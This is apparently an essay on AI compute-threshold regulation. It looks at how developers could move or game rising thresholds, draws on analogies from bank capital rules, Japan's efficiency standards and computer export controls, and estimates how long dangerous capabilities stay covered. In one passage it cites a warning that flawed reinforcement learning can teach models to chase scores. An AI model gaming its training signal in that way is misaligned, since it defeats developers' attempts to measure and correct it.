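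A developer that trains the largest model can benefit if it also owns smaller ones. AI companies commonly sell models in several sizes, and one very large training run can raise the threshold above the mid-sized ones. Under the American laws, the developer would then avoid only the separate duties for each smaller model below the threshold, and would still have to maintain a safety framework because of its largest model.

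### The price of a deliberate record

With the largest run at 10^27 FLOP, freeing a model of 2 × 10^26 takes a run above 2 × 10^27. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for turning operations into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (top speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Top speed and utilisation mean the same as in the hardware formula for training compute. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu use a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for an Nvidia H800 working with 16-bit numbers, utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

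| Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^27 FLOP | Cost of 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $1.50 | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 23% | $2.12 | $2.6 billion | $5.2 billion |
| 15% | $3.00 | $5.6 billion | $11.2 billion |

The top of the range is probably too high for a leading American company. Denain and Wu assumed low utilisation because the H800, a chip used by the Chinese companies they studied, has slower memory and connections than the H100. With 8-bit numbers, their most favourable figures give about $1.6 billion. However, they assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, which makes the same number of operations more expensive.

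As a rough check, a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's data, puts the most expensive training run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. If that run was Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, four times as much compute would cost roughly $1 billion to $4 billion at the same cost per operation. This agrees with the estimate from rental rates about as well as one could expect, since the chart instead spreads the price of the hardware over its working life.

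Neither method includes researchers' pay. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that research staff made up 29 to 49% of the cost of developing a model, and hardware made up most of the rest. A developer that only wanted to set a record could save on staff by scaling up a known design.

Very few companies could attempt it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a cutting-edge model as a multi-billion-dollar project that only five companies have been able to fund. The price is high but not impossible for those companies. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the middle estimate for a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP. But companies normally spend only a small part of their compute budget on final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took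 about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, which is also Chinese. Even if all of Anthropic's compute were for research, a tenth of a year's spending at the current rate would be about $4 billion, less than the middle estimate for the run.

Training a record-setting model for legal reasons would also tie up chips that could do other work. Transformer cites an estimate that running models took 44% of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and the training run would compete with that use for chips.

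These figures all assume a run that nobody would otherwise have made. A company already planning a run of 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP could enlarge it to 2.05 × 10^27 for an extra $300 million to $1.4 billion, and it would get a better model. If missing the ideal size by a factor of two in either direction costs $1 billion, the net cost of enlarging the run by 14% is only about $35 million. This is the most likely way for a company to set a record deliberately, and outsiders could hardly distinguish it from an ordinary decision to train a slightly larger model.

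A developer could set a record for even less money if the law counted the combined compute of merged models. Merging Elm with an equally large model and briefly fine-tuning the result would be enough. Misreporting would cost even less. With a 30% margin of error, Elm's developer could report 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and raise the offset threshold from 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^26. Regulators usually look for companies that report too little, but under the offset rule they would also have to check whether the largest developer had reported too much.

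Under the leader rule, the developer of the largest model could cheaply free it from the duties by setting a new record with a little extra training. Elm's developer, for example, could fine-tune Elm with another 1% of its original compute, register the result as a new model and hardly use it. The new model would hold the record and carry the duties, while customers went on using Elm. The extra training would cost $12 million to $56 million at Denain and Wu's prices. Applying the Commission's one-third test to records would raise that cost to between $0.4 billion and $1.9 billion.

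### Which duties would be worth escaping

A developer would weigh the cost of setting a record against the duties it would remove. Doubling the record would free about six of the 11 or so models that an offset of ten typically covers. But if the record normally grows 4.5-fold a year, it would have doubled within five and a half months anyway, so a deliberate record would only free those models sooner. It would be worth more if growth stalled, since the models might otherwise keep their duties for a year or longer.

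There seems to be no published estimate of what current American or European duties cost a frontier developer per model. The next table therefore uses assumed costs. It counts the whole saving, even though several companies would share it.

| Duty on each model | Assumed cost per model | Saving on six models | Worth enlarging a planned run for $35 million? | Worth a new run for $2.4–11.2 billion? |
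|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a report | $1 million | $6 million | no | no |
| Independent audit | $5 million | $30 million | almost | no |
| Three-month wait before release | $500 million | $3 billion | yes | only at the lowest prices |

A new training run costs far more than a developer would save by avoiding reports and audits, which are the main duties in the laws now in force. If audits became expensive, a company that owned several medium-sized models might still make a planned run larger to raise the threshold.

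The table's $500 million cost of delay assumes a model that would add about $170 million a month in revenue. Epoch AI puts the annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the tens of billions. Avoiding a licence requirement could be worth just as much. If a model is worth $5 billion, a 10% chance that the government refuses to license it costs the developer $500 million on average, not counting any delay.

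Requiring developers to use compute for safety could cost them even more. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies might have to devote 25% of their compute to safety work and publish the results. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic used 6% of its research compute for safety during one week in July, which is at most 6% of its total compute. Moving from 6% to 25% would shift about $1.9 billion of its compute spending a quarter, or $3.5 billion over five and a half months, which is more than the lowest estimate for a deliberate record.

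But no developer could escape a company-wide duty like this by setting a record under the offset rule, because its record-breaking model would be above the threshold. It would have spent billions of dollars to free its competitors from the duty, and they might have to share the cost to make the plan worthwhile. Deliberate records are therefore mainly a problem for expensive duties that apply to each model separately, such as a licence or a waiting period. A legislature that wants those duties should either attach them to the developer or use a threshold that developers can't move.

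### Ratchets and yardsticks

Economists have studied regulated firms that can influence the standard they will have to meet. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses what happens when planners base a firm's future targets partly on its current performance. A factory that beats its target earns a bonus now but gets a harder target later. If each extra unit earns the manager $1 and raises next year's target by half a unit, it also takes 50 cents from next year's bonus, which gives the manager a reason to hold back output.

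Like a ratchet, both threshold rules use this year's result to set next year's line, but they have the opposite effect on a developer, because a larger run raises the amount of compute the developer can use next year without special duties. Developers that hold back under the leader rule do so to avoid duties now, not because they fear a harder target later. A true ratchet would appear if the law made the industry's best safety record the minimum for the next year. Anthropic would then have a reason not to raise its 6%, because any increase could become compulsory.

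Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed a way to stop a monopoly from influencing its own standard. The regulator sets each firm's price according to the costs of similar firms elsewhere. A firm that cuts its costs keeps the saving because the cut doesn't lower its price. In Shleifer's model, every firm cuts costs by the efficient amount.

*Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) describes an experiment showing that the details of the yardstick matter a great deal. In it, 132 students played in pairs, each running a monopoly, and one monopoly in each pair had twice as many customers as the other. In each of at least 20 rounds, the players could talk in an anonymous chat before choosing their costs, and a formula then set their prices. Low prices were best for consumers, but the players earned the most jointly when both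 chose a cost of 12.

| What set a firm's price | Average price | Rounds in which both chose 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest cost of either firm | 11.65 | 92% |
| The plain average of both firms' costs | 10.99 | 71% |
| The average weighted by number of customers | 10.76 | 43% |
| The other firm's cost | 9.80 | 56% |

The formula based on the lowest cost did worst, and it is the one most like the leader rule, because one extreme result sets the standard for everybody. The firm with the lowest cost had no reason to cut costs further, since its own price would fall too, and neither player could gain by breaking an agreement to keep costs high. Likewise, under the leader rule, when K is greater than V, two developers can both stay just below the record without either being tempted to exceed it. Only about five companies can afford such runs, so they might not even need to discuss it.

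Basing each firm's price on the other firm's cost produced the lowest prices, and an offset rule could borrow the idea by leaving a developer's own runs out of its threshold:

Tᵢ(t) = F₋ᵢ(t)/k

Here F₋ᵢ(t) is the largest run by anybody except developer i. If each of the five models belongs to a different company, Elm's developer would face a threshold of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Dogwood's compute, and the other four developers would face 10^26 FLOP. A run of 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP by Elm's developer would raise its rivals' thresholds but not its own, so it could no longer exempt its smaller models by training a new largest model. The change wouldn't help the leader rule, which would still place duties only on the company with the largest run.

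The comparison with yardstick competition has limits. Shleifer's regulator wants firms to cut costs to the efficient level, whereas a compute threshold only selects which models need attention, and there is no right size for a training run. Students who can chat freely with no risk of a fine also collude more easily than companies subject to competition law. Still, even the best formula in the experiment left the average price at 9.80, when theory predicted 1 for players who didn't cooperate. Removing a company's influence over its own threshold weakens one motive for manipulation but doesn't prevent companies from acting together.

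### When the moving number is a ceiling

Both rules set a trigger, a size above which a developer has extra duties but may still train. A law could instead set a ceiling, above which training is illegal, and let it rise with the record. Suppose that each new run may use at most m times as much compute as the largest run before it. If every new record uses the full allowance, the record after n steps is:

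Fₙ = F₀ × mⁿ

With m = 2 and a starting record of 10^27 FLOP, the fifth new record could reach 3.2 × 10^28 and the tenth about 10^30. The limit compounds with each record, so its effect on growth depends on both m and how often developers set records.

| Permitted increase per record (m) | One record a year | Two records a year | Four records a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times a year | 2.3 | 5.1 |
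| 2 times | 2 times a year | 4 | 16 |
| 3 times | 3 times a year | 9 | 81 |

With four records a year, even the strictest ceiling in the table would allow faster growth than the assumed 4.5 times a year. Two companies could raise the ceiling for each other by taking turns, even if neither set more than two records a year. To control the pace, the law would need an industry-wide minimum interval between increases. With m = 2 and one increase a year, the record could at most double each year.

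A ceiling gives developers a stronger reason than a trigger does to set records deliberately, because a higher ceiling permits a larger run than anyone could legally make before, while a higher trigger saves money on duties for smaller models. Each record run would probably use all the compute allowed. If the ceiling is twice the previous record, stopping at 1.5 times that record would make the next ceiling a quarter lower. Record runs would therefore cluster at the ceiling, which would speed up the growth it is meant to restrain.

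Errors also compound. If every reported record were 30% too high and developers used the full allowance each time, the ceiling would be 3.7 times its intended level after five steps. Under the offset rule, by contrast, a correct new measurement of the largest run removes the effect of earlier errors. A ceiling that rises on a published timetable, whatever developers do, avoids both problems.

Current proposals for pacing AI development mostly limit something other than training compute. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies automate their own AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The size of a record-setting model wouldn't affect the waiting period, but developers would have an incentive to declare a model finished as early as possible so that the waiting period started sooner.

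According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026 using pre-training loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped that companies would agree on common limits. Unlike a compute ceiling, a limit on loss would account for more efficient pre-training. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected, IT之家 reports, that developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without lowering its pre-training loss. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warns that flawed reinforcement learning can teach models to chase scores, so a limit on loss could push developers towards a riskier method.

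Dean and Larsen would limit how a company divides its compute, regardless of the size of its largest training run. In their illustration, pacing cuts the share for research that makes models more capable from 66% to 20%, while customers get 51%. A record-size training run wouldn't raise the limit for any company. Companies would have a reason to label capability research as something else, and Dean and Larsen propose that auditors examine a random sample of the projects that companies place outside that category.

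## What happened when other regulations followed a market leader

No regulator has applied the leader rule or the offset rule to AI companies, so evidence of how firms behave when a legal threshold follows the market must come from other industries. International banking rules compare each large bank with a worldwide total. Japan bases its energy-efficiency targets on the best product on sale. In the 1990s, the US government had to keep raising the speed above which a computer needed an export licence, because ordinary machines kept getting faster.

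### Banks that shrink in December

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, decided that the banks whose failure would do the most damage should hold extra capital to absorb losses. It calls them global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. Each year it collects a set of figures from around 80 large banks, including their total size, their claims across borders and their derivatives contracts. There were 12 of these indicators until a revised method, which took effect in 2021, added trading volume. A bank's score is the weighted average of its shares of the totals:

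S = Σ w × (x/X)

Here x is the bank's figure for one indicator, X is the total for all the banks, and w is the indicator's weight. Scores are in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a bank with an average share of 1.3% scores 130. At that score, it must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. The requirement rises to 1.5% at a score of 230, and again with every further 100 points.

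Because the scores are shares, growth common to all the banks doesn't change them. No more than 76 banks could score 130 at once, and the actual number is far smaller. The 2026 list has 29 banks, only two of which changed capital level from the year before (Gandel 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, Reuters). The workload under the offset rule would stay steady for much the same reason.

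A bank's score also depends on what its rivals do. If all the others cut their activity by 5%, the score of a bank that changed nothing would rise from 130 to about 137, which gives it a reason to cut as well. Under the offset rule, only the developer with the largest training run can change the threshold for everyone else.

The weak point is that ten of the original 12 indicators, with nearly 87% of the weight, recorded the bank's position on the last day of its financial year. A bank can let short-term loans run out in December and make new ones in January, which bankers and regulators call window dressing. If a bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets has a score of 235 for most of the year but cuts it to 223 on the last day, it needs €2.5 billion less capital.

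In *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, a 2019 study for the European Central Bank, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues looked for this pattern in the euro area. They used confidential supervisory data on eight of the 12 indicators to estimate banks' scores for every quarter. They then compared the 22 banks (eight of them G-SIBs) that had to send figures to the Basel Committee with 75 that didn't. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik repeated the exercise in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (2021), using more banks, more years and ten of the indicators.

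| | Behn and colleagues | Garcia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 97 in the euro area | 166 in the EU |
| Period | late 2014 to end of 2017 | end of 2014 to early 2020 |
| Year-end fall in score, all banks | 0.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Additional fall for reporting banks | 3.1 points | 3.7 points |
| Further fall for G-SIBs | 8.2 points | 12.1 points |
| Total fall for G-SIBs | 11.6 points | about 20 points |

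These are averages, and Garcia and colleagues found that some G-SIBs cut their scores by more than 70 points. They estimate that 13 banks would have faced higher requirements in at least one year if the Committee had used the banks' autumn or spring figures. Three of them would have joined the list, and the other ten would have moved up a level. Several banks fell below a threshold every December and were back above it by March. The number of affected banks depends on assumptions about banks outside Europe, whose quarterly figures the researchers couldn't see. It fell only to 11 when they assumed that the worldwide totals also shrank by 15% at year-end, but to five or six when they also replaced the banks' reported year-end scores with their own estimates.

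Banks have other reasons to look small on December 31. Several countries charge a levy based on year-end balance sheets, and so does the fund that pays for winding up failed European banks. These levies give banks near a threshold in the capital rule no special reason to shrink, so Behn and colleagues checked whether those banks behaved differently. Among reporting banks, those within 20 or 30 points of a threshold cut their scores by about 8 points more than the rest. This is the best evidence that the capital rule itself caused part of the fall. Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found the same pattern in a worldwide sample, where G-SIBs cut the relevant exposures by roughly twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early the next year.

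The Basel Committee's own research attributes around half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing by G-SIBs, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. The industry associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA replied that the Committee had no robust evidence. Their objection is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of banks near the thresholds, though it's reasonable to doubt how much of the total contraction is deliberate.

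The Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the year, the finance research firm Finadium reported. It published its final amendments in October 2026 (Bank for International Settlements, *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework*, 2026), seven years after the European Central Bank published its study. Garcia and colleagues cite research on American banks in the 1970s and 1980s that found switching to quarterly averages undid much of the earlier window dressing of capital ratios.

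A developer can't copy the December dip, because training compute is a running total that never shrinks. It could instead leave a run unfinished until the regulator has updated the threshold. Averaging wouldn't prevent that, but a dated notice at the start of training would. The behaviour near the thresholds is more directly relevant to AI developers. A regulator with few auditors should first audit developers that report totals just under the threshold and, under the leader rule, those just behind the record.

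However, the banks had far more to gain from avoiding capital requirements than an AI developer would from avoiding an audit. Together, the 13 banks avoided having to hold over €31 billion of capital, or about €2.4 billion each. Capital isn't an expense, but shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do. If the difference were 5% a year (an assumption), each bank would save about €120 million annually, whereas an audit is assumed to cost $5 million per model. The banking evidence is therefore a better guide to what would happen under a licence or a compulsory wait than under today's reporting laws.

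Bank supervisors also have a safeguard that neither compute formula includes. In exceptional cases, they can add a bank to the list even if its score is below 130. Garcia and colleagues conclude that this kind of judgement is valuable because the mechanical score can be manipulated.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Since 1998, Japan has based legal efficiency standards on the best product on the market. Officials regularly test the products in a category, such as refrigerators, and make the efficiency of the best one the new baseline, according to the United Nations' *top runner program*. Manufacturers have four to eight years to reach it. If a company misses the target or doesn't make a proper effort, the government publicises the failure.

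The standard is flexible in two ways. A company has to reach the target only on average across its sales in each category, so it can still sell some inefficient models if it also sells enough efficient ones, according to the International Energy Agency's *Top Runner Programme*. Importers face the same requirement. Officials can also set a target above the best existing product. For small air conditioners, they set the 2010 target 3 to 4% above the best models of 2005, after discussing what was feasible with manufacturers and others, according to the International Energy Agency's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*.

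Efficiency improved in every category for which APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, published Japanese results, but by very different amounts.

| Product | Fiscal years | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol cars | 1995 to 2010 | 48.8% |
| DVD recorders | 2006 to 2010 | 45.2% |
| Refrigerators | 2005 to 2010 | 43.0% |
| Routers | 2006 to 2010 | 40.9% |
| Freezers | 2005 to 2010 | 24.9% |
| Air conditioners up to 4 kW | 2005 to 2010 | 16.3% |
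| Air conditioners above 4 kW | 2006 to 2010 | 15.6% |
| Petrol freight vehicles | 1995 to 2010 | 13.2% |
| LP gas cars | 2001 to 2010 | 12.5% |

The percentages use different scales. For cars they measure distance per litre, so a fall from 10 to 6.7 litres per 100 kilometres counts as a 50% improvement. For products that the government rates by yearly electricity use, a 50% improvement means half the consumption. Measured by consumption, petrol cars improved by about 33%, and this took three times as long as the larger improvement in refrigerators.

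Across 13 product groups, Japan's government expected an average gain of 35% and got 48%, according to the energy-efficiency website bigEE. Japan's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy credits manufacturers' efforts under the programme. But these gains are measured against earlier products, and electronics and engines were also improving in countries without such a programme. The gains may have exceeded the forecast because the standard worked better than officials hoped, or because they set easy targets.

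It is also uncertain whether leaders held back, because sales figures don't include products that were never released. A company with an unusually efficient design could keep it off the market until officials had finished testing, which would lower the target for years. But the large surplus suggests that many companies kept improving after they had met their targets, although Weitzman's ratchet predicts that they would stop. One likely reason is that efficient products earn a label that helps to sell them. A leader that already meets a strict target also benefits when its competitors have to spend money to catch up.

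Manufacturers could also exploit the boundaries between categories. Air conditioners above 4 kW of cooling capacity have a different target from smaller ones, so the maker of a 3.9 kW model might add a little capacity if the target for larger models were easier. It is impossible to tell from the published gains whether this happened, because a product that crosses a boundary is counted in the average for its new category. A compute law that set separate thresholds for, say, language models and video generators would create the same incentive.

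Top Runner has the opposite purpose from either compute rule. A Japanese company that makes a more efficient refrigerator eventually forces its competitors to match it, whereas an AI developer that completes a larger training run relieves its competitors of duties. The programme therefore offers no evidence that a leader-based trigger makes an industry safer. A closer counterpart in AI would be a rule that, for example, required every developer to match the best developer's protection against model theft a few years later.

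The delay would need to be much shorter in AI. Refrigerator makers can plan around a target four years ahead, but at the assumed growth of 4.5 times a year, the largest training run would grow about 400-fold in that time. Officials find the leading refrigerator by testing products that anyone can buy, so they don't need the companies' confidential records. An AI regulator could use this method to measure a model's abilities, but not its training compute.

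### Export limits on fast computers

The US government required licences to export high-performance computers to many countries because the machines could help to design weapons or break codes. It measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS is a measure of speed, whereas training compute is a total, but thresholds in either can become outdated as hardware improves. A computer that only a few laboratories owned one year could be an ordinary office server some years later.

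In an appendix, the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called the fixed limits obsolete and suggested that the government index them. The government instead revised them occasionally. Until September 1993, a computer counted as a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS. The Clinton administration then raised the threshold about tenfold in one step, to 2,000 MTOPS. According to the Commerce Department, President Clinton also decided that year that the government should review its computer export controls periodically.

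The first major study came from Stanford University. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) asked whether any limit still made sense and tested the three assumptions behind the export controls. The first was that some important military problems need fast computers, so a country without them could solve those problems only badly or not at all. The second was that some countries of concern have the scientists and the military means to work on such problems. The third was that the computers have features that make it possible to control them. Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer used the same test in their follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*.

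These conditions give a range for the limit. The lower bound is the speed below which control fails because too many machines are on sale in too many places. The upper bound is the speed that the important military applications need. A limit below the range burdens exporters without any benefit, and a limit above it allows the export of machines fast enough for those applications. If the lower bound rises past the upper one, no limit can work.

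The range of workable thresholds for export controls was already narrow in 1995. According to a 1998 summary by GAO, the investigative agency that works for Congress, the researchers thought control below 7,000 MTOPS would cost government and industry too much, become less and less effective, and damage the credibility of export controls in general. They found important security applications at about 7,000 MTOPS and others from 10,000 upwards. Assuming the fastest uncontrollable machine doubled in speed every two years, the lower bound would rise from 7,000 to 10,000 in about a year.

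The lower bound was also three and a half times the limit the government had set two years before. For part of that time, officials must have been reviewing licences for machines the researchers considered impossible to control. The study formed much of the basis for the changes President Clinton announced in October 1995, according to a Georgia Tech page on *Building on the Basics*. The revised policy removed licence requirements for groups of countries, depending on the computer's speed.

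The next review took longer, and when the follow-up study appeared, the Commerce Department called it "long-awaited". By then, the earlier decision had become controversial. GAO reviewed that decision in September 1998, the Stanford researchers objected to parts of GAO's review, and GAO answered them. The U.S. Senate printed the exchange with the record of a hearing. Officials who want to raise a limit have to expect this kind of scrutiny, which gives them a reason to wait until the old limit is indefensible.

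The same delays would matter more in AI. If a regulator set a threshold at a tenth of the compute of the largest run and left it unchanged for two years, the largest run would then use about 200 times the threshold at the assumed growth rate. American laws still use the 10^26 threshold from October 2023, although the compute of the largest known run has grown 24-fold since then. An indexed threshold would have avoided that delay.

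But an index would also have left out the upper bound in the Stanford test. For an AI law, the lower bound is the smallest training run that a regulator has the capacity to supervise. The offset rule follows this bound fairly well because it keeps the number of covered models roughly steady. The upper bound is the smallest run that can produce a dangerous model. It doesn't necessarily depend on the size of the largest run, and it falls as algorithms improve.

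Combined machines were another difficulty for the export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of ordinary workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer, so a buyer could assemble one from parts that were each well below the limit. A training-compute threshold avoids this particular problem because it counts the operations in the whole run, however many chips the developer uses.

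## How dangerous models drop out of coverage as the line rises

The offset rule keeps a regulator's workload steady by dropping the smallest models from coverage as the record grows. The main objection is that a model does not become safer because someone trains a larger one. Suppose testers find that Elm, the hypothetical record-holder at 10^27 FLOP, can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Once the record has grown more than tenfold, the rule stops covering new models of Elm's size, although the virus would be just as deadly.

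### How long a dangerous ability stays covered

Let g be the yearly growth of the record, assumed to be 4.5, and r the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, assumed to be 6. A developer who trains another model of Elm's size t years from now uses 10^27 FLOP. By then the offset threshold has risen from 10^26 to 10^26 × g^t, and it passes the new model when g^t equals the offset factor k:

time covered, same size = ln(k)/ln(g) = ln 10/ln 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years, or 18 months

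But a later developer who wants Elm's abilities doesn't need a model of Elm's size. Efficiency gains cut the compute required to 10^27/r^t while the threshold is rising, and the two meet when (g × r)^t equals k:

time covered, same capability = ln(k)/ln(g × r) = ln 10/ln 27 ≈ 0.7 years, or 8 months

At that point, Elm's abilities take about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold is at the same number. A threshold fixed at 10^26, a tenth of today's record, would lose the same abilities more slowly, because only the compute required would be moving:

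time covered, fixed threshold = ln(k)/ln(r) = ln 10/ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years, or 15 months

| Months from now | Compute needed to match Elm (FLOP) | Offset threshold | Offset rule covers a match? | Fixed threshold of 10^26 covers it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^26 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 | yes | yes |
| 12 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 | no | yes |
| 18 | 6.8 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^26 | no | no |
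| 24 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^27 | no | no |

The moving threshold therefore roughly halves the time that Elm's abilities stay covered, though they would eventually drop out under a fixed threshold too. Widening the offset from a factor of ten to a factor of 30 would keep them covered for 12 months, only four months longer.

The leader rule would stop covering a second model of Elm's size once a larger model set the next record. If the typical record is 3.4 times the last one, as it has been since 2020, the next would come in about ten months at the assumed growth rate. A model that matched Elm with even slightly less compute would never be covered.

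These times apply to new models. A law could make a model's legal status permanent, so that the duties attached to Elm would remain, but this would not cover an equivalent model that another developer trained with less compute.

### How fast efficiency is improving

The assumed gain of 6 times a year comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability, then related a model's place on the scale to its training compute:

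capability = a × ln(compute) + b

The slope a measures how much capability a developer gains from extra compute with the same methods, and b rises as methods improve. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained in several sizes with one recipe, give an average slope of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

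The uncertainty is large, mostly because of the slope. The Llama 2 models alone give a 4-fold gain per year, the Llama 3.1 models give a 20-fold gain, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which a regulator worried about cheap copies would want to include.

Later estimates are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess was around 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He included the later stages of training, which earlier estimates had largely missed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, looked at the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. This is the right measure for working out when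 a dangerous model can be trained with less compute than a threshold, since only one efficient developer has to manage it. The median estimate was 16 times a year and the weighted average 60, and the author expected about 20 for the following year. However, Ho warns that this method fits a line to a handful of models and has sometimes produced absurd results, such as 30,000 times a year.

Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, collects three estimates of about 3 to 4 times a year, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

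The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also raise doubts about whether small developers benefit from algorithmic progress as much as large ones. Most of the measured gain came from two changes that help more in larger training runs, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for current models, developers with small budgets would miss some of the measured progress, and dangerous abilities would reach smaller training runs more slowly than the formula predicts. The study's estimate works out to an efficiency gain of 2.2 times a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP. But it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude from smaller experiments, and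 it leaves out improvements in training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress.

The growth of the record is easier to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it grows by a factor of about 5 each year. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 each year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. This is only a rough check, because a company's spending and its largest run can grow at different rates. The next table shows for how many months each threshold would cover Elm's abilities.

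| Efficiency gain a year | Offset rule, record grows 3 times a year | Offset rule, 4.5 times | Offset rule, 5 times | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 15 | 12 | 11 | 34 |
| 3 times | 13 | 11 | 10 | 25 |
| 6 times | 10 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| 10 times | 8 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| 20 times | 7 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 50 times | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

At the assumed growth rate, the offset rule keeps models with a dangerous ability covered for 5 to 12 months across the whole range of efficiency estimates, while a fixed threshold keeps them covered for 7 to 34 months. The case against letting the threshold rise is therefore strongest if efficiency is improving slowly, because a fixed threshold would then cover these models for almost three years. If efficiency is improving 20-fold or more, both thresholds stop covering them within a year, and the choice between the two matters much less. If the largest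 model's training compute stops growing, the offset rule gives the same figures as the last column.

Efficiency gains may also be speeding up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, and was confident that growth in training compute wasn't the reason. If gains came twice as fast across the whole industry, efficiency would grow 36-fold a year instead of 6-fold, and the offset rule would keep Elm's abilities covered for about five and a half months. But Anthropic's methods are secret, so other companies may take a while to match them.

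### The case for following the largest models

Supporters of a rising threshold can accept this arithmetic. They argue that the regulator's job is to find new dangers, which will appear first in the largest models, and that the rest of society can prepare before those dangers spread.

The argument goes back to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They point out that a gain in efficiency lets more developers reach an existing level of performance (the access effect) and also lets every developer get more from the same budget (the performance effect). Suppose a smaller developer always trains with 10^26 FLOP and the leader always trains with 10^27. If efficiency improves 6 times a year, the smaller developer matches today's leader in 15 months. By then the leader has a model that would take 10^28 FLOP to train with today's methods,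 so it is as far ahead as before, or further if its budget has also grown.

On this view, companies with very large budgets will usually be the first to encounter new dangerous abilities, so the regulator should examine their models closely and make the companies share what they find. Pilz and colleagues call the time between an ability's discovery and its spread to malicious or careless people a critical period. Governments can use this time to prepare, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, or by controlling sales of laboratory equipment. Leading developers can also use their better models for defence, for instance to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

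A small regulator that has to read reports on a hundred ordinary models may miss the one with a new ability, which is a good reason not to spread inspectors thinly. There is also little point in regulating another model that can do only what thousands of people can already do with a free download. If Elm's abilities were freely available, placing duties on the next model to match it would burden its developer without making anyone much safer.

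In 2024, *Transformer* made a similar case for a rising threshold, but it proposed testing every model above a certain size for dangerous abilities and raising the threshold if the tests found nothing. The offset rule raises the threshold whatever the tests find. If testers discovered that Elm could help to make a virus, *Transformer*'s threshold would presumably stay where it was, while the offset threshold would still go up with the next record. *Transformer* also acknowledged that it was leaving aside the question of what to do when dangerous abilities reach smaller models.

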